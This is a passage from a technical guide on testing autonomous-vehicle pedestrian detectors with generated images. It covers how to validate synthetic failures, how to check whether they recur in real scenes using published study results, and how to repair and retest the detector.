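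The checker's most damaging errors are the ones it shares with the detector. Suppose 60 of the 100 real misses involve people in dark coats against trees. If the checker learned from photographs similar to the detector's, it might overlook 50 of those 60 people. A tester who discards every image the checker does not confirm would lose most of the evidence for the detector's largest weakness. When the checker finds no object, the tester should therefore have a human reviewer look at the image instead of deleting it.

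A checker can also share errors with the generator. RiskyDiff, for example, uses CLIP to keep its images close to the intended category, so a high CLIP score afterwards is not independent evidence that the images belong to that category.

### Asking people to label it

Raters should see the image without the requested label or the detector's output, mark what they see and where, and be able to answer "cannot tell". Both studies of test generators used two raters per image and included a question with an obvious answer to catch careless ones.

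People disagree most about difficult images. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two raters agreed on only 68% to 76% of the house-number images, depending on the generator, and the researchers set the rest aside. That is reasonable for comparing generators, but a tester looking for failures should ask a third person to judge the disputed images, since they may include the hardest fair ones.

Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one that a person can confidently label. This definition causes problems at night. In a 3D simulator, a man in a dark coat is present because the tester put him there, even if nobody can see him in the image. A real car could hit such a man, so the case matters, particularly if the vehicle also has lidar. A generated image has no underlying scene to check, so if nobody can find the man, the tester cannot tell whether darkness hides him or the generator never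 drew him. Simulators and real recordings are therefore better for testing the darkest scenes.

### Judging whether the scene is plausible

An image can be recognisable without being realistic. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a digitally altered image of a dog that still looks like an animal but not like a real one. A road test needs scenes that could occur, and simple geometry can rule out some impossible ones. With the camera from the earlier example, a child 1.1 metres tall is 55 pixels high at 20 metres, so a child drawn 110 pixels high at that distance would be 2.2 metres tall.

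Some automatic validators measure how much an image resembles the training data. They compress the image, rebuild it and reject it if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. Riccio and Tonella tested two of these, which agreed with people on 78% of images overall. Both accepted all 80 generated images based on ImageNet, including six that people rejected, some of which were incoherent patchworks of real textures. Another generator produced black-and-white house numbers, and both validators rejected all 46 that people had recognised. Validators that reject unfamiliar images are poorly suited to stress tests, which need unusual images.

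Similarity scores also disagree with each other. In *Semantic Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Testing using Generative AI*, Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas (2023) replaced animals in photographs, for instance swapping a dog in the back seat of a car for a panda. Of the same 2,750 images, 49% passed a structural similarity check, 58% a CLIP check and 92% a check based on FID, which compares image statistics. Structural similarity penalises intended changes, as it did in the MITRE study. A validity rate therefore means little unless the study also reports the checker and its threshold.

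FID can still help with tuning a generator. When Weissl and colleagues varied HyNeA's settings, FID closely followed human ratings of realism (a correlation of 0.82). But FID scores a set of images as a whole, so a good score does not show that a particular failure is fair.

### A validator for driving scenes

A narrower check, which compares only the road, can work better. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used diffusion models to change the weather, season or location in simulator images, and had lane-keeping software drive using the altered images. Sometimes the models also widened the road or turned a straight road into a bend. The validator therefore marks the road in the original and altered images with a segmentation network, and discards the altered image if the similarity between the marked roads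 is below 0.9.

People compared 108 pairs of images, half of which the validator had accepted. At least two thirds of the raters agreed on 87 pairs:

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Validator rejected | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 3%, which is 3 out of all 87 pairs. The validator accepted 3 of the 23 altered roads (13%) and rejected 16 of the 64 unaltered ones (25%). If a check with these error rates processed the 200 failures in the earlier example, about 13 false failures and 75 real ones would remain. The false share would fall from 50% to 15%, but the check would also discard about 25 real failures. Because the sample included only 23 altered roads, the true share of altered roads that the validator accepts could be anywhere from about 3% to 34%.

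The basic validator also checks only the road, so an image that is missing a pedestrian could pass. For tests in city traffic, the researchers added separate checks for pedestrians, vehicles, signs and traffic lights.

Some images that passed the validator were still less convincing than others. Baresi and colleagues report 600 driving failures across three editing methods, 411 of them from the method that human raters considered least realistic. They acknowledge that the lack of realism may have misled the software. However, that method's images were also the furthest from the software's training data, so some of the extra failures may reflect a real weakness with unfamiliar scenes.

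### Checking the operating conditions

A plausible image can still fall outside the vehicle's operating conditions, for instance if the fog is thicker than any the vehicle has to handle. The tester has to assess the conditions in the finished image, because they may not match the prompt. Visibility is hard to judge from a single picture, so some borderline cases will remain.

A new condition can also change the correct answer. Baresi and colleagues left out snow because a car may have to steer differently on a slippery road, so the original steering would no longer be a fair standard. A detector test does not have this problem, since the detector should still recognise a child when there is snow.

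### Running controls

Controls test whether the suspected cause produces the failure. If the tester edited a photograph, the simplest control is to pass the original through the generator without an edit. If the detector finds a child in the photograph but not in this copy, the generator's processing caused the failure. VLTest applies this control in every test by starting from the reconstructed image and using only images on which the tested model still answers correctly.

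The next control applies the earlier comparison of foggy and clear scenes to a single failure, keeping the seed and layout the same. If the tester suspects that a combination caused the failure, such as fog and a dark coat, they need four versions of the scene: neither, fog only, coat only, and both. Duan and colleagues use this design for changes to an image and a question. They rejected 22.5% of the apparent joint failures, 19.7% because the combined input failed the judge's check and 2.8% because of the versions with a single change.

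These comparisons can still mislead testers if the generator draws children badly only in fog. The clear version would look fine, and the tester would blame the fog for a drawing error, so people need to inspect both versions.

Repeating the scene with new seeds filters out failures caused by random image defects. If such a defect spoils one image in ten, the chance that it spoils at least five out of nine is about 1 in 1,100. The repetitions must use the same scene. Weissl and colleagues reran HyNeA with five other seeds and got similar image quality and running times, which shows that the method is stable but not that any particular failure recurs.

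Changing the seed will not reveal a defect that the generator produces every time, such as enlarging every car in snow. A second generator with a different design and training data may expose it, but both generators could differ from a real camera in the same way. Only a comparison with real images can show such a shared defect.

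## Testing whether synthetic failures predict real ones

A synthetic failure can pass all these checks and still never occur in front of a real camera. Suppose the detector misses a half-hidden child at dusk in most of the generated images, and people confirm that the child is there and the scenes are plausible. The tester still has to find out whether the detector would miss a real child under the same conditions.

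Claims about transfer can mean four different things:

| Claim | Example | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores agree | the detector misses about 15% of pedestrians in both synthetic and real images | one detector, plus a synthetic and a real set with the same mix of scenes |
| Models rank in the same order | the detector that does better on synthetic images also does better on real ones | several detectors, scored on both sets |
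| The same conditions are hard | dusk lowers the detector's score more than rain does, in both sets | one detector, plus enough images of each condition in both sets |
| A particular failure recurs | the detector also misses a real half-hidden child at dusk | real images of the scene that failed, and of similar scenes that passed |

A detector can fail equally often on real and synthetic images without failing on the same scenes. Suppose a tester photographs 100 scenes and makes a synthetic copy of each, and the detector misses the object in ten photographs and ten copies. Both failure rates are 10%. But if the two sets of misses are unrelated, the detector will on average miss both versions of only one scene, and it will detect the object in the real photographs of the other nine scenes where it missed the synthetic copy.

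Synthetic testing can find failures before deployment only if those failures recur on real images. A systematic failure recurs if the detector misses clearly more objects in real scenes that fit the failure's description than in similar scenes that don't, even if it doesn't fail in every scene that fits. Finding that the same conditions are hard in synthetic and real images is weaker evidence, but it helps testers decide where to collect real images. Average performance on the two kinds of images doesn't need to match, because a generator that makes every object slightly harder to see could still lead testers to real weaknesses. If detectors rank in the same order on both, the synthetic results help a developer choose between them, but they don't identify what the chosen detector will miss.

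### Average scores

Mütze and colleagues inpainted unusual objects into street photographs and ran the detectors on both the inpainted images and the 179 original photographs. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO missed 25 of the 179 real objects (14%) and 582 of the 3,539 synthetic ones (16%), but its average precision fell from 0.55 on the originals to 0.20 on the inpainted images.

The two results differ because this version of average precision also covers stricter IoU thresholds, up to 0.95. At an IoU of 0.5, the area under the precision-recall curve barely changed (0.65 and 0.66). Grounding DINO therefore found the synthetic objects about as often, but its boxes fitted the labels less closely. Mütze and colleagues suggest the objects' lack of photorealism may explain the drop. The labels may also contribute, since an inpainted object may not fill its box.

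The close match in miss rates did not hold for other prompts and detectors:

| Detector and prompt | Real objects missed | Synthetic objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, "object" | 14% | 16% |
| Grounding DINO, "object on the street" | 9% | 26% |
| OmDet, "object" | 15% | 25% |
| YOLO-World, "object on the street" | 26% | 49% |
| Faster R-CNN, no prompt | 79% | 38% |

As an estimate of the real failure rate, the synthetic rate was far too high for YOLO-World and far too low for Faster R-CNN.

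*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) found gaps in both directions between results on real and synthetic drone images. For the first test, on road debris, the researchers used an image generator to add debris to frames from real drone videos. People checked the results and drew the bounding boxes by hand. Four vision-language systems then searched for debris in 76 real and 200 synthetic images. The miss rates in the table are calculated from the study's counts of correct detections and labelled objects.

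| System | F1, real / synthetic | Objects missed, real / synthetic | False detections per image, real / synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.74 / 0.67 | 38% / 39% | 0.26 / 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.54 / 0.44 | 52% / 58% | 1.55 / 2.66 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.52 / 0.40 | 63% / 64% | 0.38 / 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.47 / 0.26 | 59% / 57% | 1.91 / 10.24 |

Every system had a lower F1 score on the synthetic images than on the real ones, mainly because it made more false detections. Miss rates on the two sets differed by no more than about six percentage points, which is encouraging for testers concerned with missed objects. But the real and synthetic images showed different scenes, so the study could not show whether the systems missed the same kinds of debris in both.

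In the second comparison, which involved vehicles and pedestrians, all four detectors scored higher on the synthetic images. A tester therefore cannot apply one study's correction factor to another study.

### The order of models

The largest studies score many models on synthetic and real images and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. If model *i* scores x_i on synthetic images and y_i on real ones, the Pearson correlation is

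r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and near 0 if there is no linear relationship. Because the formula subtracts the averages, r can be high even when every synthetic score is too low. For the four F1 scores on road debris, it is 0.98.

Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, tested 40 segmentation models, which assign a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. All were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. The researchers used Stable Diffusion to redraw Cityscapes scenes at night, in rain, snow and fog, and in the style of Indian streets. This required no real images of those conditions. They compared each model's score on the synthetic images with its score on real photographs of the same condition.

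In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about corruption filters. They also used segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, along with the same collection of real photographs taken in bad weather and at night. The table gives the correlations across models for each condition.

| Condition | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL, a larger generator | Corruption filter |
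|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.27 (brightness filter) |
| Rain | 0.86 | 0.90 | no rain filter |
| Snow | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Fog | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Indian streets | 0.71 | 0.93 | not tested |

The two studies used different sets of models, so small differences between the columns mean little. The gap for fog is large, though. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation between models, compared with 79% for a correlation of 0.89. This gap fits the earlier point that a filter may add the same amount of fog at every distance.

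Averaged over all 15 filters, the correlation with real conditions was 0.76. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that filters are a reliable substitute when the aim is to compare models. But in their results, the frost filter predicted performance in real fog better (0.68) than the fog filter did, so a tester cannot assume that a filter represents the condition it is named after.

Generated images also predicted real performance better than the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the best model on ordinary photographs will be the best everywhere. Scores on generated night scenes correlated with real performance at night more than twice as strongly as scores on ordinary Cityscapes photographs did. Loiseau and colleagues found that about 500 synthetic images were enough for a stable correlation when comparing models, but a search for rare failures may need many more.

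These results may not hold for detectors. The 40 models ranged from older networks to recent ones, and very different models are easier to rank than two versions of the same detector. Segmentation scores also depend on the area of each class, so a model could miss a distant child, who covers few pixels, with little effect on its score.

Rankings are more likely to match by chance when fewer models are compared. In the road-debris test, the four systems ranked in the same order by F1 on synthetic and real images, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. Zhi and colleagues repeatedly resampled the images to test how stable this order was. Gemini came first every time, but the order of the other three was uncertain. Only 71% of random subsets of 76 synthetic images, the size of the real set, reproduced the full order. The order also depends on the measure. Qwen3-VL missed a smaller share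 of objects than Rex-Omni on real images, but a very slightly larger share on synthetic ones.

In the test with vehicles and pedestrians, Zhi and colleagues compared detectors on 446 synthetic images of situations such as illegal parking and water rescue, and on 1,610 real images from VisDrone, a public drone dataset. Faster R-CNN came first on the real images and last on the synthetic ones, which reversed three of the six comparisons between pairs of detectors. However, the real scores were all within 2.2 points of each other, and the researchers did not calculate the uncertainty for this test. The two sets also showed different kinds of scenes, so the generator may not have caused the reversal.

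### Which conditions are hard

A tester searching for weaknesses usually has one detector and wants to know which conditions it handles badly. There is less evidence on whether synthetic tests predict this, because checking requires real images with detailed labels for each condition.

Boreiko and colleagues note that no existing dataset both contains real scenes matching the failures they found with BEV2EGO and labels each car's position, angle, colour and type. They therefore checked only the effect of occlusion. They made 600 images, using six backgrounds, by cutting cars out of real photographs and pasting one partly in front of another. The detectors' scores on these images had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with their scores on generated cars seen from the side.

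The correlation is high, but the test was narrow. The "real" images were partly synthetic too, because they contained pasted cars, which can have unnatural edges and lighting. Boreiko and colleagues averaged the correlation over different degrees of occlusion, so each value presumably compares how the detectors rank at one degree. If so, the result is mainly about ranking. It does not show whether real versions of their more specific findings, such as a partly hidden sports car on a snowy street, would also cause errors.

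Mütze and colleagues could compare individual scenes, because each photograph had one real object and 20 synthetic ones in the same place. They counted the misses in each scene and found a correlation of between 0.44 and 0.61 between the real set and the four synthetic sets, so scenes that were hard with a real object also tended to be hard with a synthetic one. The correlation was weakest for the synthetic set on which Grounding DINO's miss rate had been so close to the real rate.

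The four synthetic sets agreed much more closely with one another, at 0.90 or above, but they all came from the same kind of generator, so their agreement is not evidence about real objects. Part of the gap probably comes from having only one real object per scene, since a single hit or miss is a poor measure of how hard a scene is.

*Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues, 2021) used a more direct design. A generator redrew 500 labelled Cityscapes photographs from their labels, giving each photograph a synthetic twin with the same layout. The same segmentation model was run on both versions, and the scores of the paired images had a correlation of 0.40. On a larger set of 15,000 video frames, the correlation was 0.46, though another segmentation model had labelled those frames and its mistakes could also have affected the result. For cars and people, the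 correlations were about 0.7.

Suppose the paired scores follow a joint normal distribution, and a tester picks out the worst tenth of the synthetic images. With a correlation of 0.40, about 27% of their real twins would also be in the worst tenth of the real images, compared with 10% for images picked at random. With a correlation of 0.7, about 47% would be. The synthetic results would help the tester decide where to look, but more than half of the worst synthetic images would have real twins outside the worst tenth.

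A model may make different errors on a real image and its synthetic twin, even when both are hard. Rosenzweig and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's output whether the input was real or synthetic. Its accuracy was high, and on average even higher when it considered only errors. The image generator dated from 2018, and newer ones may do better, but pairing each real image with a synthetic twin remains a good way to check whether synthetic failures match real ones.

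A correlation between synthetic and real results doesn't cover conditions that are missing from the synthetic images. Zhi and colleagues compared their synthetic drone images with real ones of the same situations. Pedestrians appeared in 81% of the real images of illegal parking, but the synthetic ones had no labelled pedestrians. Small objects were also rare in the synthetic images. In three of the five situations, at most about 1% of synthetic objects were as small as the smallest quarter of real ones. A detector that misses distant people could therefore do well on the synthetic images.

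### Replaying failures in a second simulator

Before testing with real objects, a tester can check whether a failure found in one simulator also occurs in another. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) did this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* with PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. In each scenario, one person crossed a straight street from the right. An evolutionary search varied the car's speed and the person's position, direction and speed. It produced 400 dangerous scenarios (collisions or near misses) in each of two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They counted a dangerous scenario as a failure if PeVi did not detect the person.

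The researchers then ran each scenario in the other simulator:

| Original simulator | PeVi's original result | Scenarios | Failures in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | missed the person | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| PreScan | detected the person | 171 | 38 (22%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | missed the person | 236 | 212 (90%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | detected the person | 164 | 0 |

PeVi's failures in Pro-SiVIC predicted its failures in PreScan very well, but its failures in PreScan only weakly predicted those in Pro-SiVIC. In Pro-SiVIC, PeVi failed in 34% of the scenarios it had failed in PreScan and in 22% of those it had passed in PreScan.

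Much of this difference came from changes in how the car and the person moved, not from detection. In 106 of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared, the two no longer came close enough for the scenario to be dangerous. Among the scenarios that stayed dangerous, PeVi missed the person in 78 of the 123 where it had also done so in PreScan (63%), and in 38 of the 152 where it had not (25%). The PreScan results therefore contained some information about detection, which the change in movement partly hid.

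The explanations for the failures also transferred poorly between simulators. In PreScan, most failures involved a fast car, while in Pro-SiVIC most involved the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only condition that held in both was that PeVi failed in every scenario with the car at 72 km/h or more. Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators, and argue that expecting results to hold in the real world is too optimistic if they don't hold in another simulator.

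### Restaging failures in the physical world

The most direct test is to rebuild the scene with real objects and run the system again. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this on a test track in California. A car running Apollo, an open-source driving system, turned right while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road, pausing partway before continuing. The researchers had first run 1,294 versions of the scene in a simulated copy of the track, varying when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before stopping and how long they waited. About 2% of the simulated runs were unsafe, meaning the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

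The team chose seven versions for the track and ran each of them several times:

| Result in simulation | Versions | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe versions | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Unsafe behaviour was much more common in the versions that had been unsafe in simulation. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The true rate for the unsafe versions is still very uncertain, because five out of eight is compatible with anything from about 25% to 90%.

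These results are for the whole vehicle, not perception alone. Fremont and colleagues replayed the recorded data to look for the cause of each unsafe run, and attributed only one of the six to perception. In that run, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second and the car hit the dummy. They attributed four of the others to planning and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk. When they ran the version that led to the collision three more times, one run was unsafe because of planning and two were safe. The study therefore contains one serious missed detection on the track, and it does not establish that Apollo also missed the pedestrian in the simulation.

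Repeated runs also differed widely. In one version, the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian ranged from 3 to 14 metres. A single restaging without a failure is therefore weak evidence that the original failure was only synthetic.

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports higher failure rates from tests on a closed road, where a real self-driving vehicle was run 15 times in each of two scenes similar to the generated ones. The vehicle failed to react in time in 11 of the 15 runs in which a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstacle. It failed to change course in 9 of the 15 in which a scooter accelerated towards it during a left turn. The researchers had limited the vehicle's speed for safety, which should have made both scenes easier.

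The paper calls this definitive evidence that its scenarios identify physical risks. The runs show that the vehicle had trouble with these two scenes. But the researchers expected both to be hard and tested no easier scenes for comparison, so the failure rates do not show how well the generator separates dangerous scenes from safe ones. A vehicle that reacts late to every pedestrian would have given the same result. As with the Apollo tests, the count also covers failures of the whole vehicle, so a late reaction could come from the planner rather than from perception.

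None of these experiments measured how many of a detector's misses on generated images recurred in photographs of the same scenes. Mütze and colleagues leave placing real objects at their detectors' blind spots to future work. In their review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) find that researchers have studied synthetic data much less for validation and finding failures than for training. Testers therefore have no established recurrence rate to rely on and have to measure it for their own detector, generator and camera.

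### Measuring recurrence

Measuring whether synthetic failures predict real ones requires scenes that the detector passed in the synthetic test as well as scenes that it failed. Suppose a tester restages 20 of each, and the detector misses the real object in 12 of the failed scenes (60%) and 3 of the passed ones (15%). The synthetic result then helped predict real failures. If the detector had also missed the object in 12 of the passed scenes, 60% of the synthetic failures would still have recurred, but the synthetic test would not have distinguished hard scenes from easy ones.

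The 20 failed scenes should come from different groups, because 20 versions of a half-hidden person in front of trees would test only one weakness. The tester should choose the scenes before looking at any real results and keep the detector and its confidence threshold the same.

Restaging a scene takes a lot of work. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up their scene and calibrate the equipment, and each run then took 10 to 15 minutes. Testing a detector alone is easier and may require only a camera on a parked car and a dummy in a dark coat. Searching existing recordings for scenes that fit the description is often easier still. The recordings only have to match the conditions that the follow-up images have confirmed, such as dark clothing, trees and occlusion. Other details, such as the colour of a car parked nearby, can differ.

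If a failure does not recur, the tester has to check whether the real scene matched the generated one. The coat may have been lighter than in the generated images, or the street lamp brighter. Fremont and colleagues handled this by measuring the pedestrian's actual timing on the track and rerunning the simulation with those values. A tester can likewise measure the object's size and its contrast with the background in the photograph, then generate new images to match. If the detector finds the object in both the photograph and the new images, the restaging missed the condition that made the object hard to detect. If it still fails only on the generated images, the generator is probably the cause.

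Recording more than a hit or a miss also helps. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), a study of virtual and physical driving tests, uses a severity score from 0 to 15. A car that leaves the road in the first part of the track scores 6 if it recovers and 15 if it does not. For a detector, the tester could record the confidence and the longest run of missed frames. If the detector misses a child for two seconds in generated video and half a second in real video, the results partially match, but a simple count would record either a full match or no match.

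Some scenes, such as dense fog, are too dangerous or too rare to restage. The tester can measure how often synthetic failures recur in real conditions that are available, such as light fog, and use the result as a rough guide to the others. This assumes that the generator is about as accurate in dense fog as in light fog, which is doubtful if it learned from few images of dense fog. A failure found in a scene that can't be restaged remains a potential one, and the developer has to weigh the harm it could cause against the chance that it occurs only on synthetic inputs. The tester also has to repeat the measurement when the generator changes. In the study by Loiseau and colleagues, moving to a larger generator raised the correlation for Indian streets from 0.71 to 0.93 but lowered it slightly for snow.

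Scenes that the detector passes in a synthetic test need the same caution. In one version that was safe in Fremont and colleagues' simulation, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but in one run on the track it came within 1.94 metres. In the example above, the miss rate was 15%. If the tester had cleared 1,000 scenes using synthetic images, and the 20 restaged ones were typical, the detector would miss the real object in about 150 of them.

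## Repairing the detector and testing it again

If follow-up photographs confirm that the detector misses half-hidden adults in dark clothes in front of trees, the developer has five main ways to reduce the risk.

| Repair | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on real examples | the image shows the object, and the team can find or stage the scene | slow and expensive for rare conditions |
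| Retrain on synthetic examples | the image shows the object, but real examples are scarce | uncertain gain, and the detector may learn the generator's artefacts |
| Change the sensors or how the system combines them | the camera image contains too little information | cost, and possibly new weaknesses |
| Narrow the operating conditions | the vehicle can recognise the condition in advance | the vehicle becomes less useful |
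| Add a fallback | an independent check can catch the miss in time | false alarms, and misses of its own |

### Choosing a repair

Retraining can help only if the image contains enough information to find the person. If reviewers who know where the man in the dark coat is standing still cannot see him in the image, the developer needs another sensor, such as lidar, which doesn't depend on street lamps. Sometimes the vehicle already has the necessary data. The lidar detector CenterPoint, for example, had located many rare objects but mislabelled them, so combining it with a good camera detector could help more than adding a sensor.

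The choice between real and synthetic images depends partly on how rare the condition is. Collecting enough real examples of a very rare scene can require recording millions of frames. Staging the scene with a dummy and a dark coat may be cheaper, but not every condition can be staged.

Narrowing the operating conditions works for heavy fog, because the vehicle can stop when visibility drops. The vehicle cannot avoid every street where someone in a dark coat might step out from behind a parked car, but it can drive more slowly at dusk. If the detector only finds such a person at 15 metres, a car travelling at 14 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds has to brake at 9.1 m/s², which is close to a car's limit on a dry road. At 8 metres per second (about 30 km/h), it only has to brake at 2.5 m/s². A developer can impose a speed limit immediately, because it requires no retraining,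 and lift it once a better detector has passed its tests.

A fallback leaves the detector unchanged. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a common design in which one channel proposes an action for the car and a separate checker evaluates it. If the checker rejects the action, the car switches to a simpler channel that minimises risk.

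### Training on synthetic failures

Resnick, Litany and colleagues (*Causal BERT*, 2021) found and repaired weak groups entirely within the driving simulator CARLA. They trained a language model on written descriptions of simulated scenes, then hid one item in a description, such as the weather or a vehicle's type, and had the model fill in a plausible alternative. They rendered both versions of the scene and compared the detector's scores. After doing this for 10,000 scenes, they ranked the changes by how often each made a large difference. Scenes were much harder with a Diamondback, one of the simulator's bicycles, in 24.4% of the relevant comparisons, and with a Citroën C3 in 1.6%.

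Adding training images of the weak groups fixed them, and raised average precision for Diamondbacks by 30 points. Larger networks and more ordinary training images did not fix them. Adding images of just one group also improved all the others, which the researchers could not fully explain. However, the training and test images came from the same simulator, so the result does not show how well the detector would find real bicycles. The search also flagged dark, cloudy weather, but the detectors later did well in it, so developers should confirm a weakness before trying to repair it.

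Generated images can replace simulated ones. *SafeFix* (2025) adds validated images of a rare failure to the full original training set so that the model keeps its performance on ordinary images. Its experiments cover classifiers, not detectors.

*Joint Training of Image Generator and Detector for Road Defect Detection* (Peng, 2025) trains the two models together. The generator draws defects onto photographs of undamaged roads, and part of its training objective rewards it when the detector does badly. That reward alone could encourage the generator to draw nothing recognisable, but two other networks penalise unrealistic defects and unrealistic images as a whole. Peng tested the detector on real road images from six countries.

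| Version | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Faster Swin, an earlier method | 59.20 |
| Peng's detector without generated images | 61.47 |
| With generated images | 62.52 |
| With an added objective for image quality | 62.94 |
| With the added reward for hard examples | 63.13 |

The generated images added 1.66 points in total, less than the 2.27 points from using a different detector. The reward for hard examples contributed only 0.19 points, which could be chance variation between training runs, since Peng gives one score for each version.

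In *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection*, Félix, Dehban and Ventura (2026) trained the detector YOLOv7 on 200 real images from each of six datasets, either alone or with 50, 100 or 200 additional images containing inpainted objects. They repeated each training run with three random seeds. They chose the best number of additional images for each dataset using validation images, then measured the result on separate test images. The table gives the change in mean average precision, in points.

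| Dataset | Change on validation images | Change on test images |
|---|---|---|
| MRI | +17.9 | +10.2 |
| Underwater | +5.6 | +5.3 |
| Robotmaster | +3.5 | +3.1 |
| Cotton | +1.9 | +2.8 |
| Aquarium | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| Road Traffic | −1.5 | −2.8 |

On Road Traffic, the dataset closest to driving, the detector performed worse with every amount of synthetic data. Filtering the images raised the validation score in 7 of 18 comparisons and lowered it in the other 11. The filters checked that each edit stayed within its area, left no obvious seam and changed enough pixels. They did not directly check that the new object matched its label, so developers should still remove mislabelled images. Standard measures of image quality also poorly predicted which images would improve the detector.

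Targeting the detector's weak classes raised its score on the validation images by an average of 1.0 point, compared with 2.9 points for choosing objects at random. In Sarkar's experiment with simple shapes, random images also did better than targeted ones. But both comparisons used overall scores, and a repair could fix one narrow failure without changing the overall score much.

Developers can improve a detector by adding real photographs to its synthetic training set. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that even a few can help substantially, perhaps because real images correct shortcuts the detector has learned from synthetic artefacts. They also note that varied images often help more than realistic ones.

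### How a repair can mislead

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) shows how easily a network can pick up artefacts. When a generator had replaced one area of a photograph, networks for distinguishing generated images from real ones responded to faint traces across the whole image and failed to locate the replaced area.

An object detector could learn a similar shortcut. If every synthetic training image contains an inpainted person and no empty street has gone through the generator, the generator's traces predict a person, and the detector can reduce its training error by relying on them. Pasting only the inpainted area back into the original photograph, as Félix and colleagues did, removes the traces elsewhere but leaves them where the object is. Developers can weaken the shortcut by also inpainting patches of empty road. Testers can use similar images to check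 for it, because a detector that relies on the traces will tend to report people who aren't there.

A detector that relies on this shortcut would score well in a retest with the same generator. Suppose the old detector misses 60% of half-hidden people in both synthetic images and photographs. After retraining, it misses 5% in new images from the same generator but still misses 50% in photographs. A developer who looks only at the synthetic result would conclude that the repair had almost eliminated the problem.

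Some failures also disappear by chance, because the tester selected images that the old detector got wrong, and any retraining changes the results for borderline images. To measure the effect of the new images, the developer needs to train a control version in the same way without them, and to train both versions with several random seeds. On Robotmaster, the change in validation score had a standard deviation of more than 30 points across the three seeds, so a single pair of runs could have shown a large gain or a large loss.

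A repair can help with one problem and make another worse. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tested a robot-control model with faulty cameras. Blacking out a camera image in 20% of the training samples also helped when the main camera froze, raising the robot's success rate from 2.7% to 53.0%, but it made some kinds of physical failure worse.

Even a real improvement to one component can make the whole vehicle less safe. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate lidar monitor that brakes before a collision. They compared versions of the controller from different stages of training. The table shows results for two of these versions in tests with extra traffic.

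| | Earlier controller | Later controller |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of these crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The later controller crashed 26% less on its own but 18% more with the monitor. It had learned to avoid many of the situations the monitor handled well, and more of the remaining ones were too hard for the monitor. The simulated car was far more dangerous than any real product, and Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that such reversals are common. Their result shows that a developer cannot rule them out without testing the complete system.

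### A retest procedure

The tester should fix the procedure before retraining starts and keep the confidence threshold and the definition of a miss the same.

1. Hold back some related conditions. If the new training images show adults in front of trees, the tester can reserve children, hedges and other degrees of occlusion for the retest. Good results on these suggest that the repair covers the weakness and not just the scenes used in training.
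2. Generate new images of the failing scene with the original generator and with a second one that supplied no training images.
3. Photograph real scenes that fit the description. For the 10% limit used earlier, the detector must find the person in all of 29 independent images or in at least 45 of 46.
4. Rerun the regression set, which contains every confirmed failure from earlier rounds and similar scenes that the detector passed.
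5. Run the old and new versions on the same ordinary test images and compare them group by group.
6. Search for failures again, because the earlier search targeted the old version's weaknesses.
7. Test the new detector with the planner and any safety monitor.

Comparing the results from different kinds of image helps to identify what went wrong:

| Original generator | Second generator | Real images | Likely explanation |
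|---|---|---|---|
| better | better | better | the repair works for this condition |
| better | no change | no change | the detector learned the first generator's artefacts |
| better | better | no change | both generators differ from the camera in the same way |
| no change | no change | better | the synthetic images are hard for another reason |

In the fifth step, the tester should count the objects on which the two versions disagree. Suppose the old version misses 500 of 10,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 518, so recall falls from 95.0% to 94.8%. If the new version finds 12 people the old one missed and misses 30 the old one found, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, even though the drop in recall looks like noise. The tester should then look at what those 30 people have in common.

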